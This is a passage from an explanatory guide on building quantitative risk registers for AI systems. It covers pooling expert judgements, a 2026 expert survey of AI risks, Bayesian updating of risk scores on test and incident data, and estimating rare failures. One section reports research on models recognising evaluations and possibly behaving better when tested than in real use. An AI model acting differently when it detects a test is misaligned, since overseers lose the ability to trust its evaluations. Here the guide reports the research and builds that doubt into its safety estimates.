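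Performance weighting produced narrower distributions, giving up a little accuracy for a larger gain in informativeness. The average accuracy score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights (perfect calibration would average 0.5). The combined score, accuracy times informativeness, was typically 1.63 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights. It was twice as high in studies where the method gave all the weight to one expert, but only 1.4 times as high in the rest, so the method helps most when a panel has an outstanding member. Cooke's weights are designed to raise this combined score, so the comparison favours them, but they also did better on the simpler measure of distance from the truth. Averaging the experts' medians gave typical errors 1.65 times as large as using the median of a performance-weighted pool, and 1.46 times as large as using the median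 of an equally weighted pool. However, the weights in this comparison came from the same questions used to measure the errors.

In a second test, Cooke and colleagues asked whether experts differ consistently or only by chance. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, which removes any lasting difference between people. If the differences were due to chance, the real panel's average accuracy should exceed that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Even so, they estimate that chance could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

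The weights can be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received weight in at least one split of the questions, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100% across splits. Cooke and colleagues conclude that their test supports the method but not any particular set of weights.

Evidence from other researchers also supports performance weights, but more weakly. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, cite an earlier test on an overlapping set of studies, in which performance weights did better in 54 of 73. In their own forecasting tournament, they grouped the best performers of one year together the next year. This group did better than the others, and Cooke's weights improved its forecasts slightly, but neither difference was statistically significant.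 They also describe the opposing view of Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who argue that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure and want experiments to settle the question.

A company with three assessors and no seed questions has no basis for performance weights, so it should weight the assessors equally. It also should not give extra weight to whoever sounds most certain. Among tournament participants who had answered at least 20 questions, Hanea and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how narrow people's intervals were and their accuracy.

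### Discussion and re-estimation

A team can also let assessors revise their distributions before it pools them. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, a facilitator sends them a summary of the group's answers, and they answer again, usually over two or more rounds. The experts do not talk directly, which protects them from dominant colleagues but makes misunderstandings harder to clear up. The IDEA protocol adds a discussion to help resolve such misunderstandings.

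Answers tend to converge over the rounds, but the pooled distribution can stay the same. Suppose A and B see each other's distributions and each moves a third of the way towards the average. A now has about 42% on each of levels 1 and 2 and 8% on each of levels 4 and 5, and B has the reverse. Their means are now 2 and 4, so the part of the variance due to disagreement has fallen from 2.25 to 1. The average of their distributions is still 25% on each of the four levels, so the register entry is no more informative than before, even though A and B look closer to consensus.

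Hanea and colleagues report that critical reviews of Delphi find that experts' estimates converge but do not necessarily become more accurate, and that feedback works better when it includes the experts' reasons. B can see from a histogram alone that he is an outlier, but an explanation of how A tested the filter could give him a good reason to change his mind.

The tournament provides some evidence that discussion improves estimates. Over four years, 150 participants estimated the probabilities of geopolitical events, discussed them in groups of about ten, and estimated again. Most of those who changed their answers moved towards what eventually happened. People who commented more and shared more sources also had better scores, though this may be because conscientious people both contribute more and estimate better. Like the reef study, the tournament had no control group that answered twice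 without discussion.

### The MIT FutureTech and University of Queensland study

The largest application of these ideas to AI risk so far is the survey by Saeri and colleagues, which MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland published in June 2026. Its results are equally weighted averages of the experts' distributions.

The 272 experts came from 37 countries. Each needed at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They assessed 24 risks, which an earlier project had condensed from 1,725 entries in 74 lists. Experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise, so the number qualified to rate a risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

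For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur between 2025 and 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new AI-specific safeguards, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts. The levels cover ten kinds of harm, three of which this table shows. MIT FutureTech publishes the full rubric.

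| Severity level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible (1) | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor (2) | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| Substantial (3) | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
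| Severe (4) | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic (5) | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts used the highest level that applied, as in the Standard Intelligence manual's rule for impact. A loss of $100 billion is therefore enough to make an outcome "catastrophic", even if no one dies.

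The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Between rounds, they saw histograms of the group's answers, individual comments and summaries of those comments. The forms for later rounds already contained each expert's previous answers, which saved time but also made leaving an answer unchanged the easiest option.

### What the panel found

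The table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The last column gives a 95% interval for the panel's average probability of catastrophe.

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Average probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
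| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse or malfunction. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. Both risks have a mean severity of 3.49, but the panel gave dangerous capabilities a probability of catastrophe 4.9 percentage points higher. For example, moving 4.9 points of the dangerous capabilities distribution from "catastrophic" down to "severe", and another 4.9 from "substantial" up to "severe", would produce this difference without changing the mean. A register that recorded only the mean would therefore rank the two risks equal.

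The difference may still be due to chance in who took part. The two intervals overlap from 16.9% to 21.6%, about half the length of each, but overlap alone does not show whether the averages differ. If different people had rated each risk, a rough calculation from the interval widths would give a 95% interval for the difference of about −2 to 12 points, which is compatible with no difference. Some experts may have rated both risks, in which case comparing each person's two answers would give a more precise estimate. The evidence for a difference is stronger between dangerous capabilities and false information, where the means differ by only 0.05 but the probabilities of catastrophe differ by 8.7 points and the intervals barely overlap.

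Pragmatic mitigations lowered mean severity by 0.36 to 0.53 for every risk. The average probability of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 7% for competitive dynamics, and no risk fell below 5%. The risks that started highest fell the most. Saeri and colleagues cannot tell whether experts think those risks are easier to reduce or whether their higher starting scores left more room for reduction.

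All 272 experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most, whether or not the risks were within their expertise. The resulting ranking differed from the ranking by severity. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was 20th by severity. The experts may have been reacting to publicity about risks they knew less well, or counting harms that the rubric missed.

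The panel's answers are also relevant to the column that names a risk's owner. Experts rated users and members of the public as most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. They rated developers of general-purpose models, governments and regulators as most responsible for addressing the risks. Saeri and colleagues argue that more evidence could resolve disputes about who is vulnerable, but that disputes about responsibility are largely about values. Averaging the answers about responsibility would therefore hide a moral disagreement.

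### Severity instead of likelihood

Unlike in the Standard Intelligence procedure, the experts in this study spread probability over severity levels for a fixed five-year period. Their answers already include likelihood, since an expert who expects nothing serious to happen puts her probability on "negligible". Multiplying the mean severity by a separate likelihood level would therefore count likelihood twice.

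MIT FutureTech's charts plot each risk's expected severity against its probability of "substantial" harm or worse. Because the charts look like risk matrices, readers could easily multiply the two values, but the product has no clear meaning because both values come from the same distribution. For example, if an expert assigns 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% to the five severity levels, scored 1 to 5, that one judgement gives both an expected severity of 2.55 and a 50% probability of substantial harm or worse.

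In a company register, spreading probability over severity levels captures any tendency for frequent failures to be mild or grave, which separate ratings of likelihood and impact miss. For the medicine entry, assessors could divide 100 points among "no injury", "minor injury", "serious injury" and "death" as the worst outcome in the next twelve months. Asking for the worst outcome makes these levels mutually exclusive. The study instead asked how likely each level of harm was to occur. Several levels can occur in five years, but the points had to add up to 100, so experts had to treat the levels as alternatives without explicit instructions on how to do so.

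### Limits of the panel

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. The experts specialise in AI risk, not forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey, or rate only the risks they work on, may be more worried than their peers. Of the experts who gave a region, 79% were in Europe or North America. The probabilities summarise the experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

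The rubric has gaps. After six pilot testers objected that a $10 billion threshold for catastrophe was too low, the team raised it to $100 billion but left "severe" ending at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to no level. Levels may also not match across kinds of harm. A lasting global dictatorship might be as bad as 100 million deaths, yet the rubric puts it at the same level as 1 million deaths. Harm to AI systems did not fit any column, and the researchers warn against taking the low ratings for that risk to mean it is unimportant.

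The risks are broad and overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both national weapons programmes and lone criminals, and an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon would fall under both that heading and "dangerous capabilities". The short description of pragmatic mitigations let experts imagine different policies, and the survey had no questions about which measures would work or what they would cost.

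A reader also cannot combine the 24 answers into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the study did not collect estimates of how the risks depend on one another. If the 18 risks that reached 10% under business as usual were independent and each stood at exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but if a single chain of events caused them all, it would be only 10%.

### Three kinds of interval

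The interval from 16.9% to 26.4% is not the range that probably contains the true chance of catastrophe, although it is easy to misread that way. It is just as easy to confuse with two other kinds of spread.

| Interval | What it measures | Example from the study | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of one person's belief | How unsure one expert is about the outcome | 70% "substantial", 30% "severe" | Better evidence about the risk |
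| Spread between experts | How much their answers differ | A standard deviation of about 25 points for dangerous capabilities | Shared evidence, clearer definitions or pressure to conform |
| Sampling error of the panel mean | How much the average would vary with other experts of the same kind | 16.9–26.4% for dangerous capabilities | Recruiting more experts |

One expert's comment on unfair discrimination is an example of the first, a distribution of belief. The expert put 70% on "substantial" and 30% on "severe", reasoning that biased systems already affect many decisions but could also exclude whole groups from jobs or housing. A credible interval summarises this kind of distribution.

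The spread between experts can be estimated from the published interval. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the mean, and

standard error = standard deviation of the experts' answers ÷ √(number of experts).

For dangerous capabilities, the interval is 9.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. The study lists 120 experts in this area. If 100 to 120 of them answered, the standard deviation of their answers was 24 to 27 points, which is more than the mean of 21.5%. Probabilities can't be below zero, so answers spread symmetrically around 21.5% could not have a standard deviation that large. Many experts must have answered well below the mean, and a minority far above it.

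The variance split that showed the disagreement between A and B also works for the panel. Catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so the total variance is 0.215 × (1 − 0.215), or about 0.17. Disagreement between experts contributes the square of their standard deviation, about 0.06, so it accounts for more than a third of the panel's uncertainty about catastrophe.

With answers this lopsided, the combined estimate depends heavily on the pooling rule. Suppose 80 experts give catastrophe a 1% probability and 20 give it 90%. The average is 18.8% and the geometric rule, applied to the probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe, gives 3.8%, but neither figure is close to any expert's estimate.

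MIT's *Delphi findings*, a guide to the study's charts, misleadingly describes the bars as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic". Experts assigned probabilities to the levels rather than choosing one, and the bars show the averages. An average of 21.5% could come from a completely divided panel, in which 21.5% of experts were certain of catastrophe and the rest ruled it out, or from a unanimous panel, in which every expert gave catastrophe a 21.5% probability.

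The third kind of interval comes from bootstrapping. The analyst randomly draws a new panel of the same size from the existing one, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and calculates its average. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages forms the interval. Saeri and colleagues label it a confidence interval in the table of leading risks and a credible interval in the supplement, but it does not describe anyone's range of belief about catastrophe.

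Four times as many experts would roughly halve this interval, even if none of them knew anything new about AI. More experts also wouldn't remove an error that most of them share. In the ice sheet study, Nane and Cooke recorded where each true answer fell within each expert's distribution. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation, while differences between experts explained only 2%, so experts tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. If specialists in AI risk share a similar bias about dangerous capabilities, a larger panel would give a narrower interval around the wrong figure.

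## Updating a score when evidence arrives

Records of the system's behavior can correct an error that a whole panel shares. Using a distributional score is Bayesian only if a fixed rule updates the score on that evidence, and the Standard Intelligence procedure has no such rule.

### Two years without an injury

Suppose the five levels in the manual's example distribution stand for yearly injury probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 90%, and the medicine service runs for two years without injuring anyone. If the yearly probability is *p*, the chance of this record is (1 − *p*)². The team multiplies each level's prior by the chance for that level, then divides each product by the sum of all five.

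| Level | Yearly probability | Prior | Chance of two clean years | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.1% | 10% | 99.8% | 9.98% | 13.2% |
| Unlikely | 1% | 30% | 98.0% | 29.40% | 38.9% |
| Possible | 10% | 40% | 81.0% | 32.40% | 42.9% |
| Likely | 50% | 15% | 25.0% | 3.75% | 5.0% |
| Almost certain | 90% | 5% | 1.0% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| **Total** | | **100%** | | **75.58%** | **100%** |

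The mean yearly probability was 16.3%. It is now

0.132 × 0.1% + 0.389 × 1% + 0.429 × 10% + 0.0496 × 50% + 0.0007 × 90% = 7.2%.

"Possible" is now more probable because the clean record is much stronger evidence against the two levels above it. An assessor who enters only the most probable level would enter 3 both times and leave the score at 12, although the mean probability of injury has more than halved. The probability that the score reaches the treatment threshold has fallen from 60% to 48%.

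Three months without an injury would change the distribution much less. The chance of that evidence at each level is the fourth root of (1 − *p*). Updating on it lowers the mean to 13.8% and moves one or two points each to "possible" and "unlikely" from the top two levels. An injury in the first year would have changed the distribution much more than a clean year. The chance of that evidence at each level is *p*, so the posterior would be about 2% on "unlikely", 25% on "possible", 46% on "likely" and 28% on "almost certain", with a mean of 50%.

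The calculation assumes that the yearly probability stays the same and that, at any given level, one year's outcome does not affect the next. If the assessor gives a level zero probability at the start, it stays at zero whatever the evidence, since zero times anything is zero.

A team with several assessors has to choose whether to update before or after pooling their distributions. In the earlier example, assessor A splits her probability between "rare" and "unlikely", and assessor B splits his between "likely" and "almost certain". If the team averages their distributions and then updates on two clean years, the probability of "likely" or above is 12%. If each assessor updates alone and the team then averages the results with equal weights, it is 50%. Averaging first is better because averaging afterwards with equal weights ignores how badly B predicted the outcome. A gave the clean record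 a 99% chance and B gave it 13%, so updating the average raises A's share of it from 50% to 88%.

### How much a prior weighs

Test results usually come as counts, which suit a continuous distribution better than five levels. Suppose two engineers both expect the pharmacist filter to miss 10% of dangerous answers. One describes her belief as a Beta(1, 9) distribution and the other as Beta(0.1, 0.9). They feed the filter 50 dangerous answers, and it blocks all of them.

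Updating a beta distribution only takes addition. After *x* failures in *n* tests,

Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + x, β + n − x), with mean (α + x)/(α + β + n).

| | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean before testing | 10% | 10% |
| Mean after 50 tests, no failures | 1/60 = 1.7% | 0.1/51 = 0.2% |
| Mean after 50 tests, one failure | 2/60 = 3.3% | 1.1/51 = 2.2% |
| Mean after a single test, which fails | 2/11 = 18% | 1.1/2 = 55% |

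The engineers differ in the sum α + β, which acts as a number of earlier observations. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* interprets α and β as hypothetical patients with and without a side effect, and their sum as the prior's effective sample size. The first engineer's belief weighs as much as ten tests and the second's as much as one. With *m* = α + β,

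posterior mean = prior mean × m/(m + n) + observed failure rate × n/(m + n).

The first engineer therefore keeps 10/60 of her original 10%, and the second keeps only 1/51.

These weights reflect different views of the filter. The second engineer sees a 49% chance that it misses fewer than one dangerous answer in 1,000 and an 8% chance that it misses more than half, while the first engineer gives each of these extremes less than 1%. The second engineer expects the filter to be either nearly perfect or broken, and 50 successes almost rule out the second possibility. If the register listed only "10%", the entry would match both engineers' original estimates, and nobody could tell from it whether the new figure should be 1.7% or 0.2%.

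The beta curve fitted earlier to an assessor's four answers had α = 2 and β = 20, which gives it the same weight as 22 years of service data. Two years without an incident would lower its mean only from 9.1% to 8.3%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the beta calculation for small evaluations of language models. The usual standard error, √(rate × (1 − rate)/n), is zero when a model never fails, so 50 clean tests would seem to prove that the filter is perfect. In simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. The Bayesian intervals came close to their target. The main simulations favoured the Bayesian intervals by drawing the true rates from the same prior that the analysis used. With rates drawn from other priors, the Bayesian intervals still generally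 did no worse than the usual ones.

Bowyer and colleagues start from Beta(1, 1), which treats every failure rate as equally probable, because they want the result to depend on the data and consider personal priors hard to justify. After 50 tests without a failure, the mean failure rate is 1/52, or 1.9%. But this uniform prior is a strong assumption when failures are rare. Its mean is 50%, and a team would need about 100,000 tests without a failure to bring that down to 1 in 100,000. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) points out that the prior matters little when there are many failures to count, but that any convenient family of curves is questionable when there are few or none. A team with few or no failures should at least show the result for two or three priors.

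The same method works for graded outcomes. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two categories. A team could keep one count for each severity level and add each new incident to the count for its level.

### Counting a test as less than one observation

The 50 dangerous answers came from the engineers, and real ones may be harder to catch. Touzet and colleagues warn that laboratory results are unlikely to give certainty about a model's behaviour elsewhere. One remedy is to count each test as a fraction δ of a real observation:

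Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + δx, β + δ(n − x)).

Medical statisticians reduce the weight of data from earlier trials in this way and call the result a power prior. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* gives the formula for yes-or-no outcomes. To apply it to likelihood levels, the team raises the chance of the evidence at each level to the power δ. If δ is 0.5, two clean years count as one, and the mean falls to 9.7% instead of 7.2%.

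| Weight of each test (δ) | Mean from Beta(1, 9) | Mean from Beta(0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.2% |

No formula gives δ, and experts find it hard to judge. *Bayesian sample size determination using robust commensurate priors with interpretable discrepancy weights* (Whitehead, Wason and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of patients a trial needs often responds very unevenly to such factors. The estimates in the table also respond unevenly to δ. Raising δ from 0 to 0.2 halves the first engineer's estimate, while raising it from 0.8 to 1 only lowers it from 2% to 1.7%.

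A team can avoid naming an exact value for δ. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* repeats its analysis with discounts of 0, 50 and 100%. *Evaluating treatments in rare indications warrants a Bayesian approach* suggests varying the discount until the decision changes. Suppose the company will accept the filter if its mean miss rate is at most 2%. The first engineer, who starts from Beta(1, 9), needs a δ of at least 0.8, so she would have to make the strong claim that her invented answers are nearly as good as real ones. The second starts from Beta(0.1, 0.9) and needs only 0.08, so the invented answers can count for very little.

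### Models that recognise a test

Discounting works badly if the model behaves well because it has noticed the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed twelve models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In each of the three commercial families tested, the newest model scored highest.

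Research on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour has mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments that altered models' awareness of being tested, with effects that varied in size and direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Li and colleagues write that a model may behave worse in a test if it detects that its actions have no real consequences.

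The team can include this doubt in the calculation. Let *g* be the probability that a flawed model behaves perfectly in tests whatever it does in real use. The chance of *n* clean tests for a model with failure rate *p* is then

g + (1 − g)(1 − p)^n.

Suppose the team thinks there is a 50% chance that the medicine model gives a dangerous answer in 10% of conversations about the drug combination, and a 50% chance that it never does. Fifty clean tests reduce the probability of the flaw from 50% to 0.5% if *g* is zero, but only to 17% if *g* is 20%. Even a million clean tests would leave it at 17%, because clean tests can't cut the odds of a flaw by more than a factor of 1/*g*.

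A fixed discount has no such limit, so it is unsuitable for this problem. A million tests at δ = 0.2 still count as 200,000. The company would learn more by checking a few hundred real conversations than by adding tests of the same kind.

### Tests that repeat one another

Fifty tests are worth fewer than 50 observations if many of them are near copies. Suppose the engineers wrote ten versions of each of five answers, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. A common approximation, which follows from the variance formula for correlated estimates given earlier, is

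effective number of tests = n/[1 + (k − 1)ρ],

where *k* is the size of each group and ρ the correlation. This gives 50/5.5, or about nine tests, and the first engineer's estimate falls only to 5.2%. Bowyer and colleagues model the groups directly, giving each its own failure rate drawn from a shared distribution. In their simulations with grouped questions, only this model gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. The usual correction to the standard error failed when there was little data.

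An assessor who doubts that a program's runs are independent can eventually become less confident in it as successes accumulate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that this happens when she draws the most cautious conclusion her beliefs allow and did not start out confident enough. In some cases, a record with a few failures would reassure her more than one with none.

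An extreme example helps explain this result. A good program fails independently once in 10,000 runs. A bad one has a 10% chance of failing on every run, and otherwise works on every run. The good program has a 0.7% chance of completing 50,000 runs without a failure, while the bad one has a 90% chance. A perfect record of that length is therefore evidence that the program is the bad one, whereas one failure among successful runs would rule the bad program out.

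### Incidents that nobody reports

Injuries may have occurred even in a year without reports, because a patient who took too much of a drug may never connect the symptoms with a chatbot. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues raised under-reporting as a problem with evaluation results and also saw selective reporting in incident records.

If only 30% of years with an injury produce a report, the chance of two years without a report is (1 − 0.3*p*)². At "almost certain", this chance is 53%, compared with 1% if every year with an injury produced a report. The mean then falls from 16.3% to 13.1%, rather than to 7.2%. The company has to estimate the reporting rate, for instance by asking a sample of users what happened after they received advice.

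The filter creates a different gap in the record, because when it sends a question to the pharmacist and nobody comes to harm, the outcome doesn't show whether the model's answer was dangerous. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe the same difficulty with cars, where a safe outcome after braking does not prove that the car had to brake. They propose logging the software version, inputs and driving conditions for each decision, and judging afterwards what the right decision was. They also show that if a log counts failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers, even an analyst who tries to use it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The medicine company should therefore keep the answers that the filter blocks and have a pharmacist classify a sample of them.

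### Old evidence after a new version

Evidence from earlier versions of a model is less informative about a new version. Suppose the old version passed 1,000 tests without a failure, and the team starts from a Beta(1, 9) prior. The team could count each old test as half a test, or it could assign an 80% probability that the old tests apply in full to the new version and a 20% probability that they don't apply at all. It then runs 50 tests on the new version.

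| Result of the 50 new tests | Mean if old tests count half | Mean with 80% chance that old tests apply |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 0.18% | 0.15% |
| Three failures | 0.7% | 6.6% |

The two methods agree when the new version does well. When it fails three times in 50, the fixed discount still gives 0.7%, because the 500 imaginary successes outweigh the new results. The second method gives the old record almost no weight, since three failures would be about 1,000 times more probable if that record no longer applied. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) recommends such mixtures as protection when new data conflict with the prior. The result still depends on the chosen probabilities, and *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) lists this sensitivity as a weakness of the whole family of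 methods.

### Failures too rare to count

Even ideal tests may never produce a rare failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a model that developers trained to write secure code. Two thousand attempts typically produce no insecure answer, but that result only gives an upper limit of about 0.15% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a service with 2,000 relevant conversations a year would still fail about three times a year. If the rate were 1 in 100,000, observing ten failures would take about a million attempts.

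The method estimates the rate of a rare failure by comparing the model's word probabilities before and after safety training, then reversing the change until failures are frequent enough to measure. In one case, 1,024 attempts on the altered model produced 124 failures, or about 12%. The method uses the probabilities of those failing answers to calculate how fast the failure rate changes with each step of the reversal, then extrapolates to the real model. If each step back toward the real model divided the rate by five, for example, the 5.5 steps in this case would reduce 12% to about 1 in 60,000.

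Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. That is accurate enough for a register whose levels are tenfold apart, though an estimate near a boundary could still be one level off. The method requires access to both versions of the model, and it measures failures only for specified prompts, not for whatever users may type. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the original model. It repeatedly shifts sampling to unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

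To account for the variety of users' questions, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, even if it has not yet done so. The highest of these probabilities grow predictably as the number of questions rises, so a small test can forecast the highest probability in a much larger deployment. In 86% of the misuse cases, forecasts for 90,000 questions based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test questions and real questions come from the same distribution, so it corrects for a test being too small but not for its questions being unrealistic.

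Both methods produce an estimate with a typical error instead of a count of failures. The team should enter each estimate with its error, without inventing a number of tests to go with it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way of scoring such estimates that lets users penalise underestimates more than overestimates, which suits a safety register.

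### What the register has to store

An ordinary risk register overwrites the old score with the new one, which makes the next update impossible, so a register that supports updating needs more columns.

| Stored item | Use in the next update |
|---|---|
| Event, exposure, safeguards and model version | Deciding whether new evidence concerns the same thing |
| Probability attached to each level | Calculating the chance of the evidence at that level |
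| Each assessor's original distribution and the pooling rule | Repeating the calculation from the start |
| The prior's weight, as a number of observations | Deciding how far the estimate should move |
| Numbers of tests and failures, grouped by scenario | Counting near copies correctly |
| Discounts, reporting rate and chance of test recognition, with reasons | Recalculating when somebody revises an assumption |
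| List of evidence already used | Avoiding counting it twice |

The last item is easy to neglect. If the team updates on the two clean years and a new assessor later enters them again, the mean falls to 5.1% instead of staying at 7.2%, even though there is no new information. The same double counting happens when assessors read a test report before giving their priors and the team then updates on that report.

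Medical regulators have begun to ask for similar records. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) is a non-binding draft. The law firm Hogan Lovells writes in *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* that, under the draft, the FDA expects companies to identify all relevant earlier data, including unfavourable studies, and to state the prior's influence as an effective sample size.

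Another regulatory check would suit a risk register. Before a trial starts, the sponsor calculates the probability of success under its prior. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* calculates this for a trial meant to show that fewer than 12% of patients suffer a side effect. The probability of success is 5.8% with a Beta(1, 1) prior and 99.1% with a Beta(1, 49) prior. With the second prior, success is so likely from the start that it would be only weak evidence that the rate is below 12%.

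The team should also agree in advance on what prompts an update. Most participants in the workshop on AI risk modelling preferred to update when the evidence changes substantively, such as after the release of a much more capable model, a new evaluation or the failure of a core assumption, rather than only on a fixed schedule. They also wanted a record of each assumption, its evidence and the confidence placed in it, so that a maintainer can see which assumptions a new finding undermines. Quarterly reviews are still useful because three months without incidents is also evidence, which updates prompted only by events would miss. If an entry depends on several linked quantities, a Bayesian network can update the others when one changes, as *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes.

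## Building a risk estimate from its parts

So far, assessors have judged the probability of an injury from the medicine model directly. They could instead separately estimate each step that leads to an injury and calculate the probability from those estimates.

Estimating the parts separately takes longer, so it suits risks that are close to the treatment threshold or could cause grave harm. It helps most when a team has evidence about some of the parts but not about the whole. The medicine company has no record of injuries, but it can count conversations from its logs and test how well its filter works. Separate estimates also clarify what a safeguard does. AIGI (2025), an AI governance initiative at the University of Oxford, recommends quantitative models partly because they show whether a safeguard reduces the likelihood or the severity of harm.

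An estimate can also be split into too many steps. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues advise against dividing a step when data exist for its outcome but not for the mechanisms behind it. If a hundred similar services had run for years with the same filter, the company should count the injuries from those services rather than guess at the steps that led to them.

### Scoring a causal chain

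For the medicine entry, the chain is

expected injuries per year = conversations × P(dangerous answer) × P(filter misses it, given a dangerous answer) × P(user is harmed, given that the answer gets through).

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so the relevant figure for the filter is its error rate on dangerous answers, not its overall error rate.

The team gives each quantity a distribution. These are illustrative:

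| Quantity | Distribution | Most probable value | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations per year | PERT with limits 500 and 6,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Probability of a dangerous answer | Beta(2, 998) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Probability that the filter misses it | Beta(2, 18) | 5.6% | 10% |
| Probability that the user is harmed | Beta(2, 8) | 12.5% | 20% |
| **Product: injuries per year** | | **0.014** | **0.1** |

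If the four quantities are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means, which is 0.1 injuries a year. Multiplying the most probable values instead gives a seventh of that, because all four distributions have a longer tail on the high side. Each most probable value is therefore below its mean, and the gap grows as the values are multiplied together.

To get the whole distribution, the team can use Monte Carlo sampling. A computer draws one random value for each quantity from its distribution, multiplies the four values, and repeats this thousands of times. Four of the rounds might be:

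| Conversations | Dangerous answer | Filter misses | User harmed | Injuries per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | 0.12% | 6% | 15% | 0.02 |
| 3,400 | 0.30% | 14% | 31% | 0.44 |
| 1,300 | 0.08% | 9% | 12% | 0.01 |
| 2,800 | 0.21% | 3% | 22% | 0.04 |

Over many rounds, the average approaches 0.1 and the median is about 0.05. About 90% of the results fall between 0.004 and 0.36, which is the 90% credible interval.

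The team can turn these results into likelihood levels. If a round gives *x* expected injuries, the chance of at least one injury in the year is 1 − e^(−x). With the level ranges used earlier (0.3% to 3% for "unlikely", 3% to 30% for "possible"), about 4% of the rounds are "rare", 33% "unlikely", 57% "possible", 5% "likely" and under 1% "almost certain". With an impact of 4, the entry has a 63% chance of reaching the treatment threshold. A team that multiplied only its most probable values would get a 1.4% chance of injury, call the risk "unlikely", score it 8 and leave the model unchanged.

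### Steps that share an unknown

The calculation treats the four quantities as unrelated, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the company installs three filters in a row, and a dangerous answer reaches the user only if it gets past all three. The filters all use the same language model, and nobody has tested whether that model recognizes slang names for drugs. The team thinks there is a 50% chance that it does.

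| | Chance of getting past one filter | Chance of getting past all three |
|---|---|---|
| Filters understand slang | 10% | 0.1% |
| Filters don't understand slang | 90% | 72.9% |
| **Mean** | **50%** | **36.5%** |

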